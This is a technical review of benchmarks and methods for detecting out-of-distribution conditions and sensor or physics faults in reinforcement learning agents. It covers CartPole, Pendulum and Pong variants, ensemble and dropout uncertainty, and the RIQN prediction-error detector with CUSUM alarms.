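θ̈ = [g sin θ − cos θ · (F + m l θ̇² sin θ) / M] / [l · (4/3 − m cos² θ / M)]

Here g is gravity, F is the force of the push (positive to the right), m is the mass of the pole, M is the mass of the cart and pole together, and l is the length parameter. Suppose the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right, about 3°, and is not rotating. The agent pushes the cart to the right with a force of 10 to bring it back under the pole. With the default masses, M is 1.1, and the top of the fraction is:

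9.8 × 0.04998 − 0.99875 × (10 / 1.1) ≈ −8.59

The length does not affect this number because the only term in the top that contains l also contains θ̇, which is zero. The bottom of the fraction is 1.243 × l, so:

- at l = 0.5, θ̈ = −8.59 / 0.621 ≈ −13.8 rad/s²
- at l = 2, θ̈ = −8.59 / 2.485 ≈ −3.5 rad/s²

The same push therefore turns the longer pole back a quarter as fast.

At each reset, the environment draws all four numbers in the first observation at random between −0.05 and 0.05, whatever the length of the pole. The first observations in OOD-CartPole and ordinary CartPole therefore have the same distribution, and no score computed from them alone can distinguish the two environments better than chance.

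After one 0.02-second step, the angular velocity is about −0.28 rad/s with the default pole and −0.07 rad/s with the longer one. The other three numbers are still identical. The cart position and pole angle match because the simulator updates them with the old velocities. The cart velocity matches because the effect of the longer pole on the cart's acceleration cancels out when the pole starts at rest. An angular velocity of −0.07 rad/s is ordinary in CartPole, so a detector that looks only at states has no basis for flagging it.

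A model that had learned the default dynamics would predict −0.28 rad/s, so a detector could use its error of about 0.21 rad/s after a single step. A detector that looks only at states has to wait until the trajectory becomes unusual. This will probably happen as the agent keeps pushing in one direction to straighten the slower pole, because the cart gains speed with every push.

Pendulum may be harder still for a state-based score. Training episodes start at every possible angle, and the simulator caps the speed at 8 rad/s. Under stronger gravity, the rod therefore mostly passes through combinations of angle and speed that could also occur in training. This may be one reason the best score for each of Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's three methods was lower on Pendulum than on CartPole.

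Pong's corrupted frames differ from clean ones from the first step. Gaussian noise at level 1 changes nearly every pixel before the agent acts. A detector could identify this change from one frame without any information about the game.

A CartPole shift can also be visible from the first observation if it affects the observation directly. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* gives a 2024 example in which the cart starts at the centre of a much longer platform that lies off to one side. The physics stays the same, but the cart's starting position is already outside the training range.

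### One change at a time

Changing a single parameter makes a result easy to interpret, because there is only one possible cause. Real changes often come in combinations. A robot arm that picks up a long tool becomes both heavier and longer, and OOD-CartPole and OOD-Pendulum contain no such case. Combined changes can also cancel each other out, as the equation for Pendulum shows. In the version of the environment in PyTorch's documentation, each step updates the angular velocity as follows:

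new θ̇ = θ̇ + [(3g / 2l) sin θ + (3 / ml²) u] Δt

Mass appears only in the ratio u/m, where u is the torque, so doubling the mass and every torque leaves the motion unchanged.

The same multiple can also be a mild change to one parameter and a drastic change to another. Dividing Pendulum's length by 10 multiplies the effect of gravity by 10 and the effect of torque by 100. Multiplying the mass by 10 leaves the effect of gravity unchanged and divides the effect of torque by 10. A detector's scores for two parameters at ten times their defaults therefore do not measure its performance on equally severe changes.

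The suite also alters physics only in CartPole and Pendulum, and corrupts observations only in Pong. If a detector does better on Pong, the reason could be the type of change, the use of images or the game itself. Including a dead velocity sensor in CartPole would have helped to separate these explanations. Pendulum also uses a different training algorithm from the other two, and Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro acknowledge that more experiments are needed to confirm the algorithm's apparent effect. According to *DEEDEE*, Danesh and Fern's suite from the same year contains four sensor-based and four dynamics-based anomalies. The 2021 grids include no execution faults, such as a stuck motor.

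The visual changes are also narrow, because all four corruptions degrade the image. In *Out of Distribution Detection in a DQN using Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, a bachelor's thesis that Valdenegro-Toro supervised, Sharma (2023) trained an agent in the shooting game Doom, then replaced the wall and floor textures and changed the monster's appearance. These changes introduced unfamiliar content but left the images as sharp as before.

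### Extreme values

The smallest physics changes in the suite halve or double a parameter, so researchers cannot use it to find the smallest change a detector can recognize. For example, it does not test a motor that has lost 10% of its force through wear.

Other changes are so drastic that almost any detector that compares successive observations should notice them, which makes them of little use for comparing detectors. With a push of 100, the pole in the worked example gains an angular velocity of about 2.9 rad/s in one step, ten times the usual amount. At that speed it would tilt the full 12° to the limit in under four steps.

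Some extreme values make the task physically impossible. To swing up from hanging straight down, Pendulum's rod needs energy equal to mgl, which is 10 units at the default settings. At the maximum speed of 8 rad/s it has about 10.7 units of kinetic energy, and the maximum torque, applied through half a turn, can add another 6.3. The total of 17 is enough at the default gravity of 10 but not at 20. At a gravity of 50, one of the versions for which Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro report detector scores, the swing needs 50 units, so no controller could complete it. An alarm would still be useful in these cases, but the policy's failure would not show that it generalises badly.

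Other extreme values may have no effect. Raising the maximum torque to 40 doesn't change the behavior of a trained actor that never outputs a torque above 2, and raising the maximum speed to 160 doesn't affect a rod that never reaches 8. These versions are listed as OOD in the grid, but the policy's experience in them can be exactly the same as in training.

### Keeping the versions where the policy fails

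The third step of the procedure should remove versions like these, because a policy that behaves exactly as it did in training will not fail. The rule also focuses the test on changes that matter for safety. But the test excludes harmless changes, so it can't show whether a detector would raise alarms about them.

The policy also affects which versions of an environment count as failures. In the test with the shifted platform, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* reports low to mediocre average rewards for 11 of 16 trained CartPole models. The other five did better, so a benchmark that includes only versions where the policy fails might include this one for some models but not others.

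This affects the comparison between detectors in Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's study. Dropout, DropConnect and ensembles all change the agent's own network, so each method has its own trained policies, which can fail on different versions. The published detector scores cover 24 of the 150 versions (8 for CartPole, 5 for Pendulum and 11 for Pong). No version of CartPole or Pendulum has scores for all three methods. The trained agents failed on almost every version of Pong, yet there are no scores for level 1 or 2 of any corruption, or for the strongest pixelation, so failure does not fully explain which versions were selected.

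### Changes that last the whole episode

Every change in the suite is present from the first step to the last, so all steps from an altered version are labeled OOD and all steps from the default version are labeled clean. The policy also reacts to the change throughout. In Pong, for example, the agent chooses its actions from the corrupted images.

But because the changes are present throughout each episode, the suite cannot test whether a detector can identify when normal operation ends. Danesh and Fern's benchmark of the same year introduced changes partway through an episode.

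Changes that last a whole episode can also distort the AUROC when failure cuts the episode short. Suppose clean CartPole episodes last 200 steps and altered ones only 10. A detector that ignored the observations and simply gave earlier steps higher scores would rank every altered step above the 95% of clean steps that come after step 10, and would split the remaining 5% evenly. If the calculation pooled all the steps, its AUROC would be 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975. Short failures will raise the AUROC of a real detector in the same way if, for example, it scores steps by the spread of an ensemble's value estimates and that spread happens to be large at the start of every episode, clean or altered.

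The final steps of a failed episode look unusual whatever caused the failure. A score that only measured the pole's tilt could do well on those steps, but it would be detecting the fall rather than the longer pole.

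## 2021: how dropout, DropConnect and ensembles compared

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that ensembles detected OOD conditions best, and with a lower standard deviation than dropout or DropConnect. Their scores only partly support this. The ensemble clearly beat DropConnect on blurred and pixelated Pong images, but the two tied on the only version of CartPole that has scores for both. The study offers almost no direct evidence on whether ensembles beat dropout.

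The main tables show the best of five trials for each test, and an appendix gives the means. The means are the better guide because picking the best trial favours the method whose scores vary more. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For a CartPole pole of length 2, the ensemble's mean AUROC was 0.883 with a standard deviation of 0.064, and DropConnect's was 0.880 with a standard deviation of 0.089. Their expected best scores are therefore about 0.96 and 0.98, so DropConnect would seem to lead only because its scores varied more.

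All the scores in this table are means over five trials:

| Test | Ensemble | Other method | Same altered version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole length 2 | 0.883 ± 0.064 | DropConnect: 0.880 ± 0.089 | Yes |
| Pendulum | 0.602 and 0.573 | Dropout: up to 0.684 | No |
| Pong, motion blur at level 3 | 0.897 | DropConnect: 0.695 | Yes |

### CartPole: a tie

The difference of 0.003 at pole length 2 is far too small to matter, since its standard error is about 0.05 with five trials per method.

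The difference in spread is also weak evidence that ensembles vary least. DropConnect's standard deviation is 1.4 times the ensemble's, but with five trials each, a standard test at the 5% level would need a ratio of about 3. Dropout's spread on CartPole is comparable to the ensemble's, so the claim doesn't hold there even without a significance test.

The other CartPole scores compare methods on different altered versions of the environment. One method might be scored on a heavier cart and another on stronger gravity, so a difference between their scores could come from either the method or the change. The selection of versions could also systematically favour one method. Suppose averaging several networks gives the ensemble a sturdier policy, which fails only under drastic changes. If the benchmark keeps only the versions where each policy fails, the ensemble is tested on more drastic changes,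 which are probably easier to detect.

Early failure is a further problem because most of the altered steps then come from the start of the task and from the fall. This could distort the AUROC in either direction. The networks have seen many opening positions and probably agree on them, so a large share of opening steps would lower the scores of the altered steps, while the last few steps of a fall would raise them.

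Matched-time evaluation, which Mittag and colleagues use in their later work, addresses this problem. A simpler check, also possible in 2021, would have been to cut some clean CartPole episodes to the length of the failed ones, label them as altered, and calculate the AUROC against full clean episodes. Any result far from 0.5 would come from the episode lengths alone. Without such a check, it is hard to say how much of the 0.88 comes from detecting the longer pole.

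### Pendulum: weak scores for every method

On Pendulum, the ensemble's two mean scores were 0.602 and 0.573, not far above chance. Dropout reached 0.684, although Sedlmeier and colleagues' 2020 tests, in which dropout failed, had suggested the opposite. But the ensemble was tested on different altered versions of Pendulum from the other two methods, so dropout's higher score doesn't show that it is the better detector.

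The training algorithm, DDPG, may explain the weak signals, though Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro caution that this is unconfirmed. One possible mechanism is the limit on torque. A DDPG actor usually passes its output through a function such as 2 tanh(x), which keeps the torque between −2 and 2. If five actors produce 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 before this step, the standard deviation is 1.41. Afterwards, all five torques lie between 1.99 and 2.00, and the standard deviation is about 0.004. A detector that uses the spread of the torques would miss nearly all of the actors' disagreement.

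Swinging the rod up often takes full torque, while holding it upright takes small corrections. In an altered version where the agent never balances the rod, it would spend most of the episode at full torque, where the outputs would hardly differ. Clean episodes would consist largely of balancing, where the outputs are free to differ. The altered episodes could then even get lower uncertainty scores than the clean ones. A detector that used the critic's value estimates would avoid this problem.

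The Pendulum task itself may also be responsible, because altered physics seldom puts the rod in an unfamiliar state. Short episodes may also inflate the CartPole scores, which could explain some of the gap between the two tasks. Pendulum doesn't have this distortion because its episodes never end early.

Training a DQN agent on Pendulum, with torques limited to a few values such as −2, 0 and 2, would help separate these explanations. If its scores stayed near 0.6, the task would be the more likely cause.

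### Pong: a clear lead on blur and pixelation

The best evidence for ensembles comes from Pong, where the ensemble and DropConnect have scores on the same altered versions of the game. At level 3, the mildest motion blur with published scores, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.897 and DropConnect's was 0.695. The ensemble also scored clearly higher on pixelation.

DropConnect did better at the milder of the reported noise levels. Of the eleven Pong versions with scores, five use blur or pixelation and six use Gaussian or impulse noise. The ensemble's advantage depends on the type of corruption, so a different choice of corruptions could have produced a different winner.

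The Pong tables omit dropout altogether, and DropConnect's scores are not a substitute, although the two methods are closely related.

### Why a stronger blur can be harder to detect

The ensemble's AUROC falls as blur and pixelation get stronger. This is odd because a badly blurred image is further from the training data than a slightly blurred one, so the networks' outputs should differ more.

The networks may instead all give the same answer. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on eight image and text datasets and found that outputs often moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the single output that gives the lowest average training loss when the input is ignored. For squared error, that output is the average of the training targets.

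In their explanation, each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds a bias, a learned number that doesn't depend on the input. Training tunes the weights to patterns in familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the network, and the biases increasingly determine the output.

In an ensemble, every member learns the same task, so the members' average targets are probably similar. If a heavy blur pushed them all towards those averages, they would agree with one another and still be wrong. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) splits an ensemble's error in a way that makes this easy to see. For K estimates Qₖ with mean Q̄, and a true value Q*:

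average of (Qₖ − Q*)² = (Q̄ − Q*)² + variance of the Qₖ

Suppose five networks output 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.5 for a badly blurred Pong frame whose true value is −0.5. Their average squared error is 4.004. The squared error of their mean accounts for 4 of this and their variance for only 0.004, so a detector that uses the variance would classify the frame as familiar.

*Safe Domain Randomization* uses the variance of value estimates as an OOD signal, and its training promotes disagreement between those estimates on OOD samples. Low variance is therefore some evidence that the dynamics resemble those of training. Agreement among the members of an ordinary ensemble is much weaker evidence because they are not trained this way.

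This explanation is plausible but not proven for Pong. Kang and colleagues studied networks with fixed training targets, whereas a DQN agent's targets change as it learns. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the network. They saw the same drift towards a constant when they added noise to photographs, so the effect should not be limited to blur and pixelation.

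Another explanation is specific to the game. Strong blur or pixelation can erase the ball, leaving a frame much like an ordinary one from the pause between points. The networks have seen many such frames and would tend to agree on them. Noise would not have this effect, because it adds specks that never appeared in training.

The agent's behaviour could also matter. An agent that can't see the ball may leave its paddle in one place and lose every point in the same way, so the detector scores only a narrow range of situations. Sharma observed something similar in Doom, where the ensemble agent stood still and never fired in its failed runs with altered textures.

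A simple experiment could distinguish the agent's behaviour from the other two causes by recording clean frames, corrupting the same recording at each level, and scoring it without letting the agent act. If the variance still fell as the blur increased, behaviour could not be the reason.

### Five identical trials

The pixelation scores are the same in all five trials, most likely because nothing in those trials was random. Unlike noise and blur, pixelation always changes a given image in the same way. If the trials also reused the same trained networks and the simulator added no randomness, the agent would have played the same game five times. DropConnect is random, so its scores would repeat exactly only if the program also used the same random seed each time.

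A standard deviation of zero would then be no evidence of how reliable either method is. It also casts some doubt on the other standard deviations, because five separately trained agents would almost never produce identical scores. The trials were probably repeated runs of one trained agent. In that case the ± 0.064 on CartPole reflects different starting positions, and a newly trained ensemble could differ from the published one by much more.

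The ensemble's lead on blur and pixelation in Pong is the finding least weakened by these objections, because both methods faced the same corruptions and the gap on blur is large. It may still hold only for one pair of trained agents. The evidence does not support the general claim that ensembles detect best, or the claim that they vary least.

### Two later comparisons with different results

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained DQN agents on CartPole, Acrobot (a two-link arm that must swing upwards) and LunarLander. They used the same basic network and DQN settings for all the methods and trained each with five random seeds. The ensemble had 80 networks, and dropout used 80 forward passes.

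The OOD test replaced the observations with random noise unrelated to the agent's actions, which should be very easy to detect. In CartPole, each of the four numbers in an observation was drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For the pole's angle, that is 1 radian, or 57°, while an episode in the version tested ends at 15°. About 79% of the random observations therefore contain an angle beyond the limit.

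Dropout and the ensemble both detected this noise poorly. Two other methods did very well:

- Deep kernel learning converts the state into a set of features and reports more uncertainty the further these are from reference points learned in training.
- PostNet estimates how common such features were in training and reports more uncertainty for rare ones.

Under some technical assumptions, both methods guarantee high uncertainty for states extremely far from the training data. Dropout and ensembles don't guarantee this, because their outputs can still agree on those states.

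The ensemble's uncertainty also did not stabilize during training. Poor training may partly explain its low detection scores, since the ensemble struggled to keep a high reward on CartPole under the standard exploration strategy. These results are still better evidence on dropout and ensembles than the 2021 CartPole scores, because they come from five seeds and shared settings.

Charpentier and colleagues also multiplied the force on the cart by a random factor, similar to the altered force in OOD-CartPole. They describe such changes to the actions as the most challenging kind they tested, and none of the four methods comes with a guarantee for them. A weaker push or a longer pole may at first produce only ordinary states.

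Sharma's Doom experiment, which compared dropout with an ensemble of five networks over 20 test episodes, reversed the 2021 ranking. Dropout had an AUROC of 0.68. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.0009 in the text and 0.09 in the summary table, probably because the table left the percent sign off 0.09%.

An AUROC that close to zero means the ensemble separated the two conditions almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, with an average standard deviation of 168.6 on the original textures and 20.0 on the altered ones. Under the two-sided convention of Nasvytis and colleagues, the same result would count as 0.9991, which would mislead anyone who had set an alarm for high uncertainty.

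Sharma did not find the cause, but mentions that the rewards did not converge when the ensemble members trained independently. Networks that have not finished learning can disagree badly even on familiar frames. Another factor seems to be that all the outputs shrank together on the altered textures, where the ensemble's mean estimate fell from 84.2 to 8.9 but the standard deviation remained roughly twice the mean. The outputs would shrink this way if unfamiliar images produced a weaker signal inside the network.

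Episode length is also a problem in this comparison. In the dropout test, clean episodes ended within 71 steps, while altered ones ran to the 300-step limit. Failure lengthens episodes in Doom but shortens them in CartPole, so altered episodes can have more steps than clean ones in one study and fewer in the other.

In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues cite the 2021 results to support the idea that models trained on the same transitions disagree more when data is scarce or the dynamics have changed. Their detector measures how much an ensemble's predictions of the next state disagree, and they describe this as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not a complete anomaly score. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro built their 2021 ensembles from the agent's own network, which does not predict the next state, so their scores are at best indirect evidence for that detector.

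## 2021: faults that begin in the middle of an episode

Danesh and Fern published their benchmark in July 2021, five months before the CartPole, Pendulum and Pong suite. In each altered run, conditions are normal until a fault begins at a random time step, so researchers can measure how soon a detector reacts.

They also built a detector for it, an ensemble of five networks that predicts upcoming observations and measures the prediction error. The detector separated sensor faults from clean operation well, with AUROCs of about 0.92 to 0.96. It did worse on changes in the physics, at about 0.77 to 0.83, and its false-alarm rate was around 10%.

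### The environments and faults

The benchmark has seven environments. CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot come from OpenAI Gym. Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D are walking or running robots simulated in the PyBullet physics engine. For each environment, Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 clean trajectories of a trained policy and 1,000 anomalous trajectories for each type of fault.

Four of the eight faults affect the sensors. Danesh and Fern describe them in *Anomalous RL Environments*, the benchmark's code repository. The settings in the last column are illustrative.

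| Fault | Reading after onset | If the true value is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | True value plus a new random number at each step | 0.43, then 0.58, then 0.51 |
| Shutdown | Zero for the rest of the run | 0 |
| Miscalibration | True value times a constant | 0.60 with a constant of 1.2 |
| Drift | True value plus an error that grows over time | Off by 0.01 at first and by 0.10 later |

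The policy acts on the sensor readings, so a sensor fault soon also changes the real movement. The noise at one step is unrelated to the noise at the next, but Nasvytis and colleagues later dropped this simplification.

The effect of a sensor fault depends on what the sensor would have read. In LunarLander, the two leg-contact readings are zero until the craft touches down. If one of these sensors shuts down in mid-air, its output does not change, so no detector could notice the fault until landing. Miscalibration likewise has no effect on a reading of zero.

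The other four faults change the dynamics. Two add wind, each in a different direction, one changes gravity, and one changes components of the agent's body. Where actions are discrete, the wind alters only some of them, so many steps after the fault begins still follow the normal physics. If the wind altered 20% of the left pushes in CartPole, and half of all pushes were to the left, only 10% of the steps would be abnormal. A detector that recognised all of these, but scored the other 90% like clean steps, would have an AUROC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. To do better, it would have to keep track of recent abnormal steps or detect the wind's later effects on the trajectory.

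### Two rules for choosing faults

Danesh and Fern's benchmark leaves out faults that make the policy fail soon after onset. Danesh and Fern explain in *Anomalous RL Environments* that such faults are too easy to detect and give no opportunity to test how robust the agent is. For example, they chose the mean and standard deviation of the noise in each environment so that it would not cause failure soon after onset.

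Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro did nearly the opposite when they scored detectors on versions where the trained policy fails. Three cases show how the rules differ:

- A push ten times the normal force can topple CartPole's pole within a few steps. Only Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's rule would include it.
- A slightly miscalibrated sensor never causes a fall. Only Danesh and Fern's rule would include it.
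- A joint sensor drifts for 100 steps before the robot starts to limp, and the robot falls 50 steps later. Both rules would include it.

Danesh and Fern's rule tests whether a detector can give a warning while the policy still performs adequately, whereas Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's tests whether it can detect conditions that the policy cannot handle. A detector that reacts only to large deviations might do well on the second test and fail the first.

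Neither rule is enough on its own. A detector gets credit under Danesh and Fern's rule for every alarm it raises over a harmless miscalibration, but a robot that stopped for each one would be of little use. The most direct measure of early warning would be the share of failing runs in which the alarm comes before the failure, along with the number of steps left to respond. Measuring this requires faults that cause failure after a delay, like the drifting joint sensor.

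Like the other rule, Danesh and Fern's rule depends on the policy. A benchmark built around a sturdier walking policy could include stronger wind, so the same detector might get a higher score just because the policy had improved.

### Predicting a range of readings

The detector is built from recurrent implicit quantile networks (RIQNs). An RIQN predicts a distribution of possible values for each number in the next observation, rather than a single value.

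It does this through quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that 90% of outcomes fall below. A network can learn to predict a quantile q, at a level τ between 0 and 1, by minimising this loss for each observed value x:

loss = τ(x − q) if x ≥ q

loss = (1 − τ)(q − x) if x < q

At τ = 0.9, the loss penalizes predicting too low nine times as much as predicting too high by the same amount. The best prediction is therefore one that only a tenth of outcomes exceed.

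An implicit quantile network takes the quantile level τ as an extra input, so one network can predict every quantile. Its prediction for a random τ is a random sample from the predicted distribution. Danesh and Fern tried 4, 8, 32 and 128 samples per reading. Four did worse, but using more than eight brought no clear gain.

The recurrent part is a memory of 64 cells that carries information from one time step to the next. This helps when a single observation doesn't contain enough information to predict the next one. In one version of the paper, removing the memory reduced the AUROC for one-step predictions from 0.951 to 0.81 on Acrobot and from 0.944 to 0.83 on Ant.

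To predict further ahead, the network treats its own predictions as if they were observations. The number of steps it looks ahead is called the horizon, and Danesh and Fern tested horizons of 1, 10 and 20. There are two difficulties with this:

- **The number of samples explodes.** If each of eight samples leads to eight more at the next step, then after ten steps there are 8¹⁰, or about 1.1 billion, for every number in the observation. Danesh and Fern avoid this by averaging the samples after the first step, which keeps the total at eight per number.
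- **Errors build up.** A small mistake at the first step becomes part of the input at the second. Their code includes scheduled sampling, a training method that gradually replaces real inputs with the network's own predictions, so that the network learns to cope with its mistakes.

The anomaly score is the average L1 error, meaning the average absolute difference between the predicted samples and the observation that occurred. The detector averages this error over the five networks. With K networks, s samples and M numbers in the observation, the score can be written as:

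score = [1 / (K·s·M)] × Σ |predicted sample − observed value|

The sum runs over all the networks, samples and numbers. If all five networks predict an angle of 0.5 and the observed angle is 0.9, the error is 0.4, which could be strong evidence of a fault. A detector that measured only how much the networks disagree would output zero in this case.

Disagreement between the networks can still raise the score. If one network predicted 0.7 and another 1.1, their average would be exactly right, but their average error would be 0.2. The score therefore combines the networks' shared mistakes with their disagreement. It also includes ordinary randomness, because samples from a wide distribution usually miss the observed value even when nothing is wrong.

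Averaging the error over the observation weakens the signal from a single bad sensor on robots with many sensors. If the prediction for one sensor is off by 1 and the others are perfect, the score is 1/8 for an observation with eight numbers but only 1/24 for one with 24. Taking the largest error instead would preserve that signal, but it would also make the score more sensitive to the least predictable sensor. Danesh and Fern's code, *recurrent implicit quantile networks* (2021), includes an option for comparing the two methods.

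### Turning errors into an alarm

A single large error may be chance, so the detector doesn't raise an alarm from each score separately. It uses CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control. The original method adds up how far each value exceeds a target, with a small allowance subtracted each time:

gₜ = max(gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − target − allowance, 0)

The alarm goes off when g exceeds a threshold. Under normal conditions the allowance keeps pulling g back to zero, while a lasting increase in x makes g grow at every step.

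Danesh and Fern's version has two settings, a threshold and a drift. The same names appear in *detect_cusum.py*, a function from a Python package for detecting events in data, so they may well have used that function. It works differently from Page's method, because it adds up the changes from one step to the next:

gₜ = max(gₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) − drift, 0)

The function keeps a second sum for falling values, and both sums restart from zero after an alarm. The table shows the two methods applied to anomaly scores that jump from about 1 to about 2 at the third step. The target is 1.0, and both the allowance and the drift are 0.2.

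| Step | Anomaly score | g, adding up excesses | g, adding up changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 1, Page's method raises an alarm at step 4, and the method based on changes never does. The method based on changes needs a threshold below 0.7, and even then it can raise an alarm only for a short time, because g shrinks again as soon as the score levels off at its new height.

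The function handles a slow rise even worse. If the anomaly score rose by 0.05 per step, a drift setting of 0.2 would cancel every increase, and g would stay at zero however high the score became. If Danesh and Fern did use this function, their alarm would be poorly suited to detecting a slowly drifting sensor. Their AUROC would not reflect this weakness if they calculated it from the anomaly scores before applying CUSUM.

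The documentation for *detect_cusum.py* recommends setting the drift to half the expected change, or so that g is zero more than half the time. The second option is more practical here, because nobody knows in advance how large a fault will be. After setting the drift, the user adjusts the threshold until the number of false alarms or the delay is acceptable.

The settings may also need retuning for each environment. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) used the RIQN detector as a baseline and adjusted its threshold and drift to improve its performance on larger observations. Settings tuned on examples of the faults being tested will give better results than can be expected on unfamiliar faults.

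### Why dynamics faults were harder to detect

AUROCs are higher for sensor faults (about 0.92 to 0.96) than for dynamics faults (about 0.77 to 0.83), probably because a change in the physics alters a single step very little. By CartPole's equations, one push changes the angular velocity of a pole leaning 0.05 radians by about 0.28 rad/s. Raising gravity from 9.8 to 12 alters that result by only about 0.0035 rad/s. A sensor that exaggerated the angular velocity by 10% would shift the reading by 0.028 rad/s, eight times as much. A prediction model therefore has to be very accurate to detect the change in gravity after one step.

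Some physics changes have larger effects. Quadrupling the length of the same pole produced an error of 0.21 rad/s in one step. But Danesh and Fern's rule excludes changes that quickly make the policy fail, so the remaining changes tend to be milder and harder to detect.

It is also unclear how much better than an uninformative detector an AUROC of 0.83 is in this kind of test. Consider a score that simply counts the time steps since the start of the episode. If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere in an episode of fixed length, late steps are much more often OOD than early ones. Measuring time t as a fraction of the episode, the clean steps before onset have density 2(1 − t) and the OOD steps have density 2t. If the clean scores come from before the onset in the same set of runs, the counter's AUROC is:

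∫ 2t(2t − t²) dt from 0 to 1 = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

A counter that ignores the observations would therefore do as well as the RIQN detector did on dynamics faults. If the fault always began at the same time step, the counter would have an AUROC of 1. Matched-time evaluation would reduce its AUROC to 0.5.

Randomizing when the fault begins doesn't remove the effect of time, so 0.5 is not necessarily the right AUROC baseline for these results. This doesn't mean that the RIQN detector's scores only tracked elapsed time. Its errors could even be largest at the start of an episode, when its memory is empty, which would lower its AUROC.

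### Looking further ahead

Longer prediction horizons helped only with slow sensor drift. If a sensor's error grows by 0.01 per step, a one-step prediction misses the next reading by only 0.01, because it starts from a reading that already contains nearly all of the error. A ten-step prediction misses by about 0.10. If ordinary prediction errors are around 0.02 at one step and 0.05 at ten, the drift is visible only at the longer horizon.

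Looking further ahead has no such advantage for most other faults. A sensor that suddenly reads zero, for example, can cause a large error in the very next prediction, and predicting later steps mainly adds ordinary prediction error.

Longer horizons also delayed the alarm. In one version of the paper, the average delay on Acrobot was 2.5, 11.4 and 22 steps at horizons of 1, 10 and 20, and on Hopper it was 2, 11 and 20.9 steps. The extra delay is about as long as the extra horizon. This is odd, because a ten-step prediction made just before the onset should already fail to match the first faulty readings. The predictions may have been too imprecise for the fault to stand out until it had affected all ten steps, or the extra delay may come from how the code matches predictions to observations.

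At the shortest horizon, the anomaly scores were clearly useful. With the original observations as the signal instead, detection took 6.4 steps on Acrobot and 5.8 on Hopper. A detector that fired at random on 10% of steps would take ten steps on average, so if the false-alarm rate was also around 10% here, the delays at a horizon of 10 were no better than chance.

### One network or five

Danesh and Fern also compared a single RIQN with the ensemble of five. At a horizon of 1, the ensemble raised the AUROC by about 0.03 to 0.075. This comparison isolates the effect of ensembling better than the one with dropout and DropConnect, because it changes only the number of networks, not their type or the score. Danesh and Fern attribute the gain to the ensemble's handling of epistemic uncertainty.

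The size of the gain is uncertain, however. Another version of the paper, which also tests the detector on a simulated F-16 fighter jet, reports much smaller differences at the same horizon:

| Environment | One network | Five networks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.934 | 0.951 | +0.017 |
| CartPole | 0.898 | 0.910 | +0.012 |
| LunarLander | 0.914 | 0.910 | −0.004 |
| Ant | 0.940 | 0.944 | +0.004 |
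| HalfCheetah | 0.912 | 0.920 | +0.008 |
| Hopper | 0.914 | 0.916 | +0.002 |
| Walker2D | 0.912 | 0.922 | +0.010 |

The average gain from using an ensemble is only 0.007 here. The mix of faults may explain the discrepancy. The AUROCs in this table are close to those for sensor faults, which a single network already detects well, leaving little room for improvement. An ensemble may help more with dynamics faults, whose small effects are harder to distinguish from a single network's errors.

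In the version with the smaller gains, memory mattered far more than the number of networks. Removing memory lowered the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.15 across Acrobot, Ant and one of the F-16's autopilots, at all three horizons. Most of this detector's performance therefore seems to come from comparing predictions with what happened and from using the recent past. The ensemble adds a modest improvement but requires training and running five networks.

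### Too many false alarms

Danesh and Fern considered their detector's false-alarm rate far too high for practical use. CartPole runs at 50 steps per second, so an alarm on 10% of clean steps would mean five false alarms every second. If each alarm stopped the machine or called a human operator, the controller could hardly run. Even a rate a thousand times lower would produce one false alarm every 200 seconds, or 144 in an eight-hour shift.

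Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then catches real faults later or misses them, especially the mild faults this benchmark emphasizes. Better predictions would reduce both problems, because smaller errors during clean operation make a small change in the physics easier to detect.

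## 2022 to 2023: ensembles that predict the next state

Value-network uncertainty measures how uncertain the agent's predictions of future rewards are. Danesh and Fern's detector instead measured how far a predicted observation was from the one that followed. In 2022 and 2023, researchers explained why reinforcement learning needs its own kind of anomaly detection and built PEDM, a detector that uses an ensemble to predict the next state and checks whether the prediction matches what happened.

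Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) argued in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier studies had really been doing ordinary anomaly detection. In reinforcement learning, an agent can make an anomaly worse by acting on it. In their example, an agent drives over a shelf that has moved, and products fall off, block the way and damage the agent.

Many existing tests had no such chain of events. Researchers added noise to observations or switched to new game levels, and the detector scored each observation separately. A standard computer vision model could very likely have spotted many of these changes. The criticism covered the CoinRun policy entropy study, which three of the five authors had co-written.

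Müller and colleagues credited Danesh and Fern with a first step towards more suitable tests, but thought that noise, dead sensors and miscalibration were too easy to anticipate. Designers can train an agent to cope with such faults, which may make them not worth detecting. Müller and colleagues wanted tests to include anomalies that belong to the task, such as road workers or unfamiliar traffic signs, and changes that develop over time.

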